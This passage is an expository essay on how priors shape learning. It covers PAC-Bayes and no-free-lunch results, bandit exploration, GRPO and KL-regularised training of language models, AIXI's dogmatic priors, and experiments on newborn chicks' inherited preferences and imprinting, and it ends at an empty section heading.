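*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) emphasises that the guarantee doesn't require the prior to be true. A misleading prior only weakens the guarantee. The guarantee does require independent examples and a prior that was fixed before the learner saw them. An inherited prior meets the second condition because evolution fixed it before the animal hatched. A prior from pre-training may not meet it if the pre-training data included the examples.

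The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, though many learners need fewer. Langford proves that for some problems nobody can improve the bound much without further information. But it counts every rule as a separate chance of being misled, so it overestimates the number of examples needed when many rules make nearly the same predictions.

### No prior helps in every world

Since priors add up to 1, a learner can favour one rule only by giving others lower priors. Giving every rule the same prior doesn't solve the problem, as the number puzzle showed. If berries differ in ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of berry and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for sorting them. With equal priors, the Occam bound is more than 7,100 examples, several times the number of kinds. For any kind of berry the learner hasn't seen, exactly half the rules that fit the examples classify it as safe, so the learner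 can only guess.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible rule with equal weight. A method that beats guessing in some worlds must do worse than guessing in others, so no prior helps in every world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, a sum that is large when the learner gives weight to the rules that are likely in its world.

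In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that many standard learning algorithms can be justified relative to a model, against the view that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. These algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that represents a bias. One can reasonably ask such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to its model, and mathematicians can prove that it does. The choice of model then needs its own justification. A natural justification for an inherited prior is that it worked in the environments where the animal's ancestors lived, but this justification weakens the more the present environment differs from those.

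The equal-weight average also includes a vast number of worlds with no pattern, whereas real data are usually much more regular. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) therefore puts a prior that favours compressible rules into the margin formula above. This gives useful guarantees even for networks with many more weights than training examples, because the solutions they find on real data are often highly compressible. Wilson also concludes from the bound that it matters which solutions the prior favours, not how many the network could represent.

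### Learning from one's own attempts

Now suppose that nobody shows the bird any berries. It has to choose among many actions, only one of which brings food, and it tries the right one with probability p each time. If the tries are independent and failures teach it nothing, its first success takes 1/p tries on average. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10⁻⁶ and 16,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 1.6%. If a different prior raises p a thousandfold, to 10⁻³, the learner can expect about 16 successes in the same number of tries, and the chance of none is about one in nine million.

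| Prior probability of the right rule or action | Examples that are enough when someone supplies them (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) | Tries for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 29 |
| 10⁻³ | 99 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 168 | 3 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 306 | 3 trillion |

The two columns measure different achievements, a fairly accurate rule and a single success, but the number of tries grows much faster than the number of examples. In the last three rows, each step down multiplies the tries by at least a thousand and less than doubles the examples.

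The difference comes from how much each piece of evidence rules out. A labelled example can eliminate half of the remaining rules, whereas a failed try eliminates only one action. Someone guessing a number between 1 and 1,000,000 needs at most 20 guesses if told "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess. If told only "right" or "wrong", they need about 500,000 guesses on average when they never repeat one, which is half as many as when they guess at random without remembering failures.

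### Why a group of failures teaches a network nothing

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, raise the probability of actions that did better than some baseline and lower the probability of actions that did worse. A popular version for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether that answer's probability is raised or lowered, and by how much.

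If one answer in a group of 16 is right, the average reward is 0.0625. The right answer's advantage is 0.9375 and each wrong answer's is −0.0625, so the update favours the right answer. (GRPO usually also rescales the advantages, which doesn't change their signs.) If all 16 are wrong, the average and every advantage are 0, so the update for that question is zero and the model is no more likely to answer it correctly next time.

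All K independent answers in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this for groups of 16. At p = 0.1, about 18.5% of groups contain no right answer, and at p = 0.3, only 0.33% do. But at p = 10⁻⁶, only one group in 62,500 contains a right answer. The 16,000 tries in the earlier example would make 1,000 groups, which would most likely produce no useful updates.

All-wrong groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) tracked groups of 16 during one training run and found nearly 45% were all wrong early on and about 35% at the end. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), models with a larger share of all-wrong questions had lower relative test scores, with a correlation of −0.86. That doesn't prove the missing updates caused the lower scores, since a weaker model would fail more questions anyway.

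Learning can be slow even without bad luck in sampling. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the probability of the right action through p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If that action pays 1 and all others pay 0, the expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). At p = 10⁻⁶ the slope is about one in a million. Even with the exact slope, a learner with a step size of 1 would need around a million steps before p rose much. The number of steps again grows as 1/p.

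### A better option that the learner never tries

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a simple model of exploration. The learner pulls one arm per round and sees only what that arm pays. Suppose there are two arms. The learner knows that the first pays 0.5 per round. It has never tried the second, which pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.8.

The learner's prior for the untried arm is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown success rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), so a learner with the prior Beta(1, 9) expects the untried arm to have a success rate of 0.1. Each success on that arm adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

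A greedy learner compares its estimate of 0.1 for the unfamiliar arm with 0.5 for the known arm and pulls the known one. This teaches it nothing about the other arm, so it makes the same choice in every later round and loses 0.3 each time. Yet its prior would be easy to overturn. If it were forced to pull the better arm, its estimate would typically rise above 0.5 after about 14 pulls.

Thompson sampling adds randomness that depends on how unsure the learner is. In each round, the learner draws a possible value for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The chance that a draw from Beta(1, 9) exceeds 0.5 is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so the learner first tries the better arm after about 512 rounds on average. If that pull succeeds, the learner's belief about the arm becomes Beta(2, 9) and the average wait until the next try is about 93 rounds, but if it fails,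 the average wait is 1,024 rounds.

With the prior Beta(1, 49), the chance is (1/2)⁴⁹, or about one in 560 trillion. At one pull a second, the learner would wait about 18 million years on average. If someone else chose the arm, the learner would overcome even this prior after about 80 pulls. In the first section's terms, it would be fairly slow to unlearn its prior, but its main problem is non-discovery.

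### Direction and strength

Beta(1, 49) is more pessimistic than Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.02 instead of 0.1. It is also stronger, counting for as much as 50 observations instead of 10. Beta(5, 45) isolates the effect of strength, because it is as strong as Beta(1, 49) but has the same mean as Beta(1, 9). With Beta(5, 45), Thompson sampling first tries the better arm after about 2.4 billion rounds on average, compared with 512 rounds with Beta(1, 9).

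A strong prior in the right direction does no such harm. A learner that begins with Beta(45, 5) expects an average reward of 0.9 from the arm, so it pulls the arm at once, and its estimate is nearly right.

Optimistic and pessimistic errors also lead to very different losses. Suppose a greedy learner starts with a Beta(9, 1) prior, which gives an expected reward of 0.9 for an arm whose true average reward is 0.2. It typically switches to the known arm after about 14 pulls, having lost 0.3 per pull, or about 4 in total. A pessimistic greedy learner loses that much every 14 rounds indefinitely. An optimistic error therefore tends to correct itself, and designers sometimes make artificial agents optimistic on purpose.

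A greedy learner can get stuck even without a bad prior. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a standard example in which the learner begins with one sample of each arm. If the better arm gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, the learner never tries the better arm again. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, this happens 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. Related work has proved that such failures remain likely after many initial samples and also affect Bayesian learners, which update a prior by the rules of probability.

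But a greedy learner can do well when many arms are good. If it wrongly abandons one good arm, it soon finds another, which *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls "free" exploration. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) reports a simulation with 2,000 arms, 50,000 rounds and some prior information about each arm. A greedy learner that used this information averaged 156 less reward than always pulling the best arm, while Thompson sampling averaged 908 less. With misspecified priors, the shortfalls were 177 and 1,166. Strong priors are therefore most dangerous when good actions are rare and the prior makes them look bad.

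Thompson sampling can also miss useful actions. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives an example with 100 arms, one of which never gives a reward but reveals a lot about the others. Thompson sampling never pulls that arm because the prior gives it no chance of being the best. Similarly, an animal that climbs a hill to look around gets no food from the climb but learns where the food is.

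### Rewards that compete with a prior

When developers train a language model by reward, they often add a penalty that keeps it close to the pre-trained model. Let π₀(a) be the probability the pre-trained model gives to answer a, and π(a) the probability after further training. Training aims to maximise

expected reward − β × Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

where Σ means a sum over all answers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. The designer sets β, the weight of the penalty.

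At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) to be the same for every answer, where r(a) is the reward for answer a. Solving for π gives the optimum

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as the prior and exp(r(a)/β) as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

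Suppose the right answer has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the right answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its weight becomes 0.022, while the weights of all the other answers add up to nearly 1, so it gets about 2% of the probability. At β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the right answer gets 99.8%. It gets half the probability at β ≈ 0.072. π₀ sets which answers the prior favors and β sets how strongly it favors them, and a small change in β can determine whether the reward or the prior has more influence on the result.

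If the right answer's prior probability π₀ is exactly 0, its probability stays 0 at any β, because multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0. This is a restriction bias. Any positive prior, however small, is a soft bias that a large enough reward or a small enough penalty can overcome.

But the formula describes only where training would end if it took every answer's reward into account, not how training gets there. At β = 0.05, the optimum gives the right answer a probability of 99.8%, yet a model that starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶ has only a 1.6% chance of producing that answer at least once in its first 16,000 attempts. Until it does, the rewards it receives are the same as if the right answer didn't exist.

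*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that a language model needs "coverage" to explore efficiently, meaning that the pre-trained model already gives near-optimal answers enough probability. Under further assumptions, the model can explore in stages and needs coverage only for each fragment of the answer. For example, if an answer takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts. If it could check each step before going on, it would need about 40 tries in all. But many tasks have no reliable way to check a half-finished answer.

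### A dogmatic prior for an ideal agent

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an extreme test of whether more intelligence would help a learner that gets stuck. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each a prior above zero, updates by the rules of probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. It isn't computable, so no real machine could run it.

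Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even this agent can get permanently stuck. For any policy π that a computer could follow and any small positive number ε, there is a prior that gives every environment a probability above zero, yet makes AIXI follow π for as long as it expects a future reward above ε from doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of all environments. For the proof, Leike and Hutter define another environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives no reward from then on, a condition they call "hell". The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

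While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. Scaled to sum to 1, these probabilities stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It expects more than ε from following π, so it continues to do so.

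In the two-armed bandit, let π be "always pull the known arm" and let ε = 0.1. The agent is 91% sure that pulling the other arm leads to hell. Even if it expected perfect reward forever in the remaining 9% of cases, switching would be worth only about 0.09, compared with 0.5 for staying. The agent therefore never pulls the other arm and never learns that it is safe and better.

This problem doesn't arise when the task is only to predict a sequence that a program generates. Swapping one such universal prior for another then changes the total number of errors by at most a constant, because the agent sees the correct answers whatever it does. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and stays wrong only about the actions it avoids.

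The theorem proves that such priors exist but doesn't show that they are common. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but they couldn't find a natural prior to recommend instead. They also describe conditions under which the trap fails. An agent that cares only about the next reward can't be deterred by the threat of hell. The result doesn't hold in environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake, as long as the agent looks further and further ahead.

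*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, is another solution. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one environment from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In the bandit example, about one draw in eleven would be an environment without the threat, so the agent would sometimes be willing to pull the other arm.

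### How much a wrong prior costs Thompson sampling

Most wrong priors are less extreme than a dogmatic one. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured the cost of a wrong prior when the world draws each task at random from some true prior. They compared Thompson sampling that uses the true prior with Thompson sampling that uses a wrong one. If average payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the difference in expected total reward over H rounds is at most

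2H² × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

In each round, the two learners choose differently with probability at most 2 × TV, so the probability that they differ at least once in H rounds is at most 2H × TV. If they do differ, the learner with the wrong prior can lose at most 1 per round, or H in total. Multiplying the two gives the bound, 2H² × TV. With TV = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 over 10 rounds and at most 20 over 100. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is 2,000, which is more than any learner could earn, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that in the worst case the loss does grow with the square of H, at least while H is small compared with the number of arms.

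This is reassuring about nearly correct priors, but only on average over tasks. Suppose a prior is correct except that it rules out a kind of world that occurs one time in a thousand. Its TV is 0.001, so the average loss over a short life is small, but an animal born into that rare world may still never find the right action.

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) instead measures loss in a single true world. The learner has two actions and considers two possible worlds, giving the true one a prior of p. In the hard case, one action pays 0.5 in both worlds, and only the other action can reveal which world is real. A learner that assigns high probability to the wrong world mostly picks the uninformative action. Over T rounds, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to √(T/p). Reducing p from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies this loss by about 316, if T is at least a million,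 but only roughly triples the number of examples in the Occam bound.

A learner can also estimate its prior from earlier tasks, as in meta-learning. In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues gave learners six arms and ten rounds per task, with payoffs that tended to rise and fall together in groups of three. A learner that spent 5,000 tasks estimating the prior, including these links between arms, eventually performed almost as well as one that knew the true prior. The performance of a learner that ignored the links levelled off well below that. The method worked because the learner chose arms at random during the early tasks. An outer loop that never tried a particular arm would have no data to correct its prior for that arm.

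### The danger of exploring everything

A learner that never gives up on any possibility can overcome a strong prior that hides the right action, but its exploration can destroy it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows this for asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. Such an agent can't stay stuck on the worse arm forever. But in an environment where it can get itself destroyed, it will almost surely either be destroyed or lose the ability to get itself destroyed, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

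The argument begins with a proof that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent tries some course of action 50 times and then stops for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives it maximum reward forever after the 51st try. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again. The same applies after any number of tries, so the agent must keep repeating every possible course of action forever, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one of them is fatal 1% of the time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

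The theorem assumes that no course of action keeps future reward close to the maximum forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. A slightly weaker version applies to agents that are optimal only on average over time. These include the Thompson sampling agent, so one of the remedies for a dogmatic prior is itself dangerous. The definition of optimality doesn't rule out traps, because a trapped agent counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could in the trap.

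One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. He would have lost nothing if a prior had ruled out flying from the start.

Giving up can also be sensible when no action is dangerous. In another example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time, then 1 at every step from then on. The agent begins with a 50% belief that this time will never come, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step. At the start, the uncertain action is worth trying because its expected value is at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. After a failure at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the uncertain action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops. If the change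 comes at step 101, the agent will miss it, but it had no good reason to expect a change then.

Suppose an animal has 1,000 meals left, each worth 0.5, and finds a new food. There is a 1% chance that the food is better and would raise the value of every meal to 0.8, and a 1% chance that a taste is fatal. Tasting it gains an average of 0.01 × 300 = 3 and loses an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5. The animal therefore does better on average with an inherited aversion to the food, even though the aversion stops it from discovering the food when the food is better.

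Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, usually acts on its own beliefs but sometimes lets the mentor choose, more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it outperformed both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it is only as safe as its mentor, and it isn't guaranteed to find a good action that the mentor never takes. The same is true of a chick that copies a hen.

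### What the idealised models leave out

Real learners generalise from one action to another, which most of these calculations ignore. A chick that gets water from one dull surface may become more willing to peck at others. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so training on easy questions can raise its chance of answering a hard one correctly from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ before it has ever done so. In that case, 1/p calculated from the starting value of p greatly overstates the wait. Generalisation can also lengthen the wait, if success with one action teaches the learner to avoid the one it needs.

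The models also assume that a learner carries out the action it chooses. But young animals are clumsy, and a peck that misses a shiny object may land on something useful. Hunger and thirst can change what an animal will try, and its preferences may shift as its brain matures. Each of these can raise p without any reward, so a prior that would trap an ideal agent for millions of years might trap a real chick for only an afternoon.

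The models take p as given, but an observer has to estimate an animal's p from its behaviour. If a chick pecks 1,000 times and never at the dull bowl, the observer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.003, assuming the pecks are independent. That record fits a p of 0.003, at which the chick would probably find the water within another thousand pecks, but it also fits a p of 10⁻⁹, at which the chick would die of thirst first.

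## Experiments on newborn animals: inherited biases and fast learning

Researchers infer a chick's priors from how it behaves when it first sees something, because nobody can read them from its genome. Newly hatched chicks have many unlearned preferences, most of them weak, and some fade within days. Chicks then build on these preferences by learning quickly. A chick reared with a single object can recognise it from angles it has never seen. It is less clear how much of that speed depends on inherited knowledge of the visual world, because some neural networks without such knowledge can learn much the same thing from the same views.

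### How controlled rearing works

Most of these experiments use controlled rearing, the modern version of Spalding's method. Experimenters choose everything an animal hatched in the dark sees and record what it approaches. They usually show it two objects at once, on screens at opposite ends of a box. They divide the time the chick spends near one object by the total time it spends near either object, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. Some put the chick in a running wheel between the screens and measure how far it runs in each direction.

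Experimenters leave out chicks that don't move, because they give no score. In one experiment by Freeland and colleagues, 22 of 62 chicks stayed in the middle of the box. Approach is also ambiguous, because a chick may go to an object to follow it, to peck at it or to find out what it is. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes chicks that saw a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes with the first colour they worked to see the other one, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. A chick tested at 15 minutes could therefore seem to prefer unfamiliar objects even though it had learned the first one.

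Small differences in method may matter too. Researchers had reported that newborn chicks learn which shapes tend to follow which in a sequence. *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability* describes a preregistered attempt to reproduce this with more than 250 times as much data per chick, and its results cast doubt on whether newborn chicks have this ability. The findings may conflict because the ability varies with a chick's strain and sex, as Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2020) report in *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex*.

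### What inexperienced chicks approach

Two spots above a third, arranged like eyes and a mouth, attract newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face. Movement also attracts them. Points of light attached to the joints of an animal walking in the dark are enough to suggest an animal. Versace and Vallortigara report that inexperienced chicks prefer these points to points showing the same animal rotating stiffly. They also prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves only when something hits it.

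Chicks also favour objects that move upwards. Elisabetta Versace, one of the researchers, told Smithsonian Magazine that water flows down and rocks fall, so steady movement against gravity is usually a sign of life. Other preferences concern simpler features of an image. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) studied how naive chicks respond to regularities in the brightness of neighbouring points.

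Biologists call these unlearned preferences predispositions. Many would lead a chick to its mother, and some might help it choose her over its siblings. Freeland and colleagues measured the colours of red junglefowl, the closest living relatives of the chicken's wild ancestors, and found that hens have redder heads than chicks. They then offered chicks hatched in the dark one large red square or five small ones with the same total area. Of the 46 chicks that chose, 35 went to the large square first. When the squares were yellow, many more chicks stayed in the middle, and those that chose no longer favoured the large one. Size therefore seems to matter more when the object is red.

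The preferences are far from specific to hens. McCabe notes that naive chicks prefer a stuffed junglefowl to artificial objects because of features of its head and neck, but that a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator, also attracts them. He suggests such a broad preference may be good enough if a lost chick is likely to have more hens than predators around it.

Most of this evidence comes from domestic chickens, and many experiments use strains bred for meat. Human newborns also look longer at face-like patterns and at the movement of walking animals, and young tortoises have similar predispositions. This makes it less likely that the preferences result from domestication, but three kinds of animal are a small sample.

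### Learning the individual

A predisposition can direct a chick towards hens in general, but the chick has to learn which hen is its mother. It does this by imprinting, which requires no food or other reward, only exposure to the object during a sensitive period that typically lasts a few days. Ducklings can imprint in about half an hour, and what they learn can include whether two shapes match. Ducklings that had seen either a matching or a mismatched pair of shapes later preferred new pairs of the same kind.

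Timing affects what a chick treats as one object. In experiments that McCabe reviews, chicks saw two stimuli in turn, for the same total time. Chicks that saw the stimuli alternate every few seconds later took longer to learn to tell them apart than chicks that saw each one for half an hour. In nature, views that follow each other quickly usually belong to the same hen, so grouping them would help a chick recognise her from the front, the side and the back.

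Brain damage can remove a preference that a chick learned by imprinting while leaving its unlearned predisposition for hens. After experimenters destroyed a forebrain region called the IMM, chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, but chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed junglefowl lost only part of theirs. Later work explained that the junglefowl had features that attract chicks without any learning, whereas the box was attractive only because the chicks had learned it.

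Versace and Vallortigara describe a theory that fits this result. In it, one system, CONSPEC, contains general information about what a caregiver looks like, and another, CONLERN, learns to recognize the particular individual. The lesions show that the unlearned preference can survive without the IMM. A lesion that removed the preference for hens but left imprinting intact would be stronger evidence that the two systems are fully separate.

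Part of the chicks' preference for hens survived the destruction of the IMM, their learning region. This fits Byrnes's argument that evolution supplies fixed circuits and blank learning regions rather than a pre-trained network. If the IMM came with knowledge of hens, destroying it should have removed the preference. But the IMM is only one part of the forebrain, and the rest might still hold inherited structure.

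### Colour biases after imprinting

Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, tested whether a predisposition changes what a chick learns from the same amount of experience. Each chick hatched in the dark and then spent a day in a cage where a coloured circle 5 cm wide moved across one of two screens. The circle was red, orange, yellow, blue, turquoise or green, with about 50 chicks for each colour. The next day, the chick repeatedly chose between the circle it had seen and one of another colour from the range between red and yellow or between blue and green.

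How strongly chicks preferred the colour they were reared with depended on the colour. Chicks reared with red or blue clearly preferred it to very different colours, while those reared with yellow, orange or green showed little or no preference. Chicks reared with turquoise preferred it to two greens but preferred a blue they had never seen to turquoise. A learner without colour biases would instead prefer its own colour more strongly as the alternative became more different. It would also show the same preference whether it learned red and was tested with yellow or the reverse, because the two colours are equally far apart.

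Different levels of interest during the first day can't explain this. When each group saw its own circle beside a blank screen, it spent between 68% and 73% of its time near the circle.

Another 223 chicks chose between colours in their first two hours of sight. They spent 65% of their time with red rather than yellow and 55% with blue rather than green. They also preferred blue to turquoise but had no preference between red and orange. So the colours that produced clear results after imprinting were ones that chicks already preferred.

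Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Every colour begins with a value, and the chick chooses colour *i* over colour *j* with probability

value of *i* / (value of *i* + value of *j*)

In the model, red and orange start with about twice the value of yellow. Each step of imprinting multiplies the value of the colour on the screen by 1.01. Very similar colours gain almost as much, and distant colours gain almost nothing.

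After 100 steps, which Wang and colleagues use to represent one day, the familiar colour's value has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. A chick reared with red would then value red at 2.7 and yellow at 0.5, and choose red 84% of the time. A chick reared with yellow would value yellow at 1.35 and red at 1, and choose yellow only 57% of the time, because it needs about 70 of the 100 steps to cancel its initial bias towards red.

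After 300 steps, which represent five days, the figures are 98% and 91%, so the initial bias hardly matters. Wang and colleagues tested this by rearing new groups of chicks with red or yellow for five days. Both groups strongly preferred the colour they were reared with to distant colours. The chicks reared with yellow were slow to unlearn a bias, but they were certain to discover yellow because the only coloured circle in their cage was yellow.

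In the model, the chicks learn every colour at the same rate, and they come to prefer red sooner only because they start with a bias towards it. The experiments are therefore evidence that evolution set the chicks' starting point, but the results can be explained without a faster learning rule for red.

The model accounts for 98% of the variation in the choices of chicks reared with red for one day, 81% after five days with red, and 74% after five days with yellow. It accounts for only 39% after one day with yellow, because those chicks showed little preference. The good fits are slightly less impressive than they look because the model represents one day as 100 steps but five days as 300 rather than 500.

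Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why evolution might favour red, even though a junglefowl hen is mostly brown. They treat the chick as a Bayesian learner, for which a colour is a useful sign of a hen if it is common on hens and rare elsewhere. Using databases of the colours of leaves, flowers, soil and rock, they found that browns and greens dominate the natural world and that red is rare. Brown feathers would therefore be hard to pick out against that background, while a reddish face would stand out. If this explanation is right, naive chicks should prefer red to brown, which others can test.

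The explanation works less well for blue. Blue is also rare in nature, but a rare colour helps chicks recognise a hen only if some hens have it, and the hens in the study are brown, yellow and reddish. Colour preferences also depend on the situation. Protti‑Sánchez, Mayer and Rowland (2023), in *In paired preference tests, domestic chicks innately choose the colour green*, found that chicks chose green over red. Many poisonous insects are red, so chicks may benefit from avoiding red food even if it helps them to follow a red hen.

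### A preference that fades within days

Some predispositions fade quickly even without experience to correct them. In *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019) studied chicks' preference for objects that change speed, as animals do, in three Italian breeds that farmers had bred separately for 20 years. Each chick ran in a wheel between two screens. On one screen, a red disc moved at a constant 4.6 cm per second. On the other, the disc started at 3.4 cm per second, jumped to 19.6 and dropped back to 3.4, averaging the same speed as the first.

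Within a day of hatching, the chicks did 59% of their running towards the disc that changed speed, and the breeds did not differ overall. Three days after hatching, other chicks that had stayed in darkness until the test showed no preference, doing 49% of their running towards that disc. These older chicks ran more than the younger ones, so they had not lost interest in the screens. Since they had seen nothing in the meantime, the preference must have faded as their brains matured.

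The later test included only two of the breeds because the researchers had run out of eggs of the third. In the first test, 29 of 117 chicks never moved, and in the later one, 26 of 77 never did. Still, the result fits other findings. Two-day-old chicks prefer the movement of a walking animal, but experimenters did not find this preference in five-day-olds. Human babies lose their early preference for face-like patterns at about two months.

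### Why several weak biases can beat one strong one

Versace and de Bivort (2026), in *Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience*, argue that weakness is useful when an animal has several biases that work together. This could explain how a preference of 59% that lasts two or three days helps a newborn find its mother. In their mathematical model, biases should evolve for cues that are common in the target and rare in the background, as in the argument about red. An animal should also respond most strongly when several such cues occur together, because this rarely happens by chance.

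Suppose a chick can use three cues: redness, upward movement and a face-like pattern. Each is present in 80% of hens and 10% of other objects, so each cue is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely to appear in a hen as in another object. This is the cue's likelihood ratio. If the cues are independent, their ratios multiply, so all three together have a likelihood ratio of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

The difference matters most when hens are rare. If one object in 100 is a hen, an object with one known cue has about a 7% chance of being a hen, while an object with all three cues has an 84% chance.

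A chick approaches in response to a single cue if its bias toward that cue is strong, but needs two or three cues together if its biases are weak.

| What makes the chick approach | Hens approached | Other objects approached | Share of approached objects that are hens, if 1 object in 100 is a hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only cue (one strong bias) | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Any one of three cues (three strong biases) | 99% | 27% | 4% |
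| At least two of three cues (three weak biases) | 90% | 2.8% | 24% |
| All three cues (three very weak biases) | 51% | 0.1% | 84% |

Adding more strong biases makes the chick approach more of the wrong objects, because each bias can mislead it on its own. If the chick instead has three weak biases and needs two cues before it approaches, it misses fewer hens and approaches fewer wrong objects than with a single strong bias. If the biases are so weak that it needs all three cues, it rarely approaches the wrong object but ignores about half of all hens.

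These numbers depend on the cues being independent, and in nature the cues often aren't. A polecat has a face, can climb and moves like an animal. If anything with one cue, hen or not, has all three, then seeing all three is no more informative than seeing one, and the likelihood ratio falls from 512 back to 8. Combining cues works well for telling a hen from rocks, leaves and running water, but less well for telling her from other animals.

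A weak bias also does less harm when it is wrong. Suppose a chick has to choose between a red bucket and its mother. If it prefers the bucket by two to one, the chance that it avoids its mother in ten separate choices is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. If it prefers the bucket by 1,000 to one, the chance is 99%. In the model of Wang and colleagues, cancelling the stronger bias would take about 690 steps of continuous exposure to the mother, ten times as many as cancelling the weaker one. But if the chick has to approach its mother to learn about her, the average wait for the first approach rises from 3 choices to about 1,000. A weak bias therefore mainly protects the chick from failing to discover its mother.

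A short time window also limits the harm, because a bias that disappears by the third day can't mislead the chick after that. But even a brief bias could have lasting effects if it leads the chick to imprint on the wrong object. McCabe reports that experimenters can get a chick to switch to a second object by exposing it to that object for long enough, although the chick tends to go back to the first over time.

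It is not yet clear that each chick's biases are weak. In the experiment on changes of speed, the average preference was 0.59, but individual scores varied about as much as if they had been spread evenly between 0 and 1. An average near 0.5 could come from many chicks with mild preferences or from a mixture of chicks with strong preferences in opposite directions. Each chick took the test only once, so the data can't separate these possibilities. Some inherited behaviours are certainly strong, including the fixed sequences of movements called fixed-action patterns. Versace and de Bivort built their model partly to explain existing results. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026), its predictions have yet to be tested on animals and machines.

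### Networks that see what chicks see

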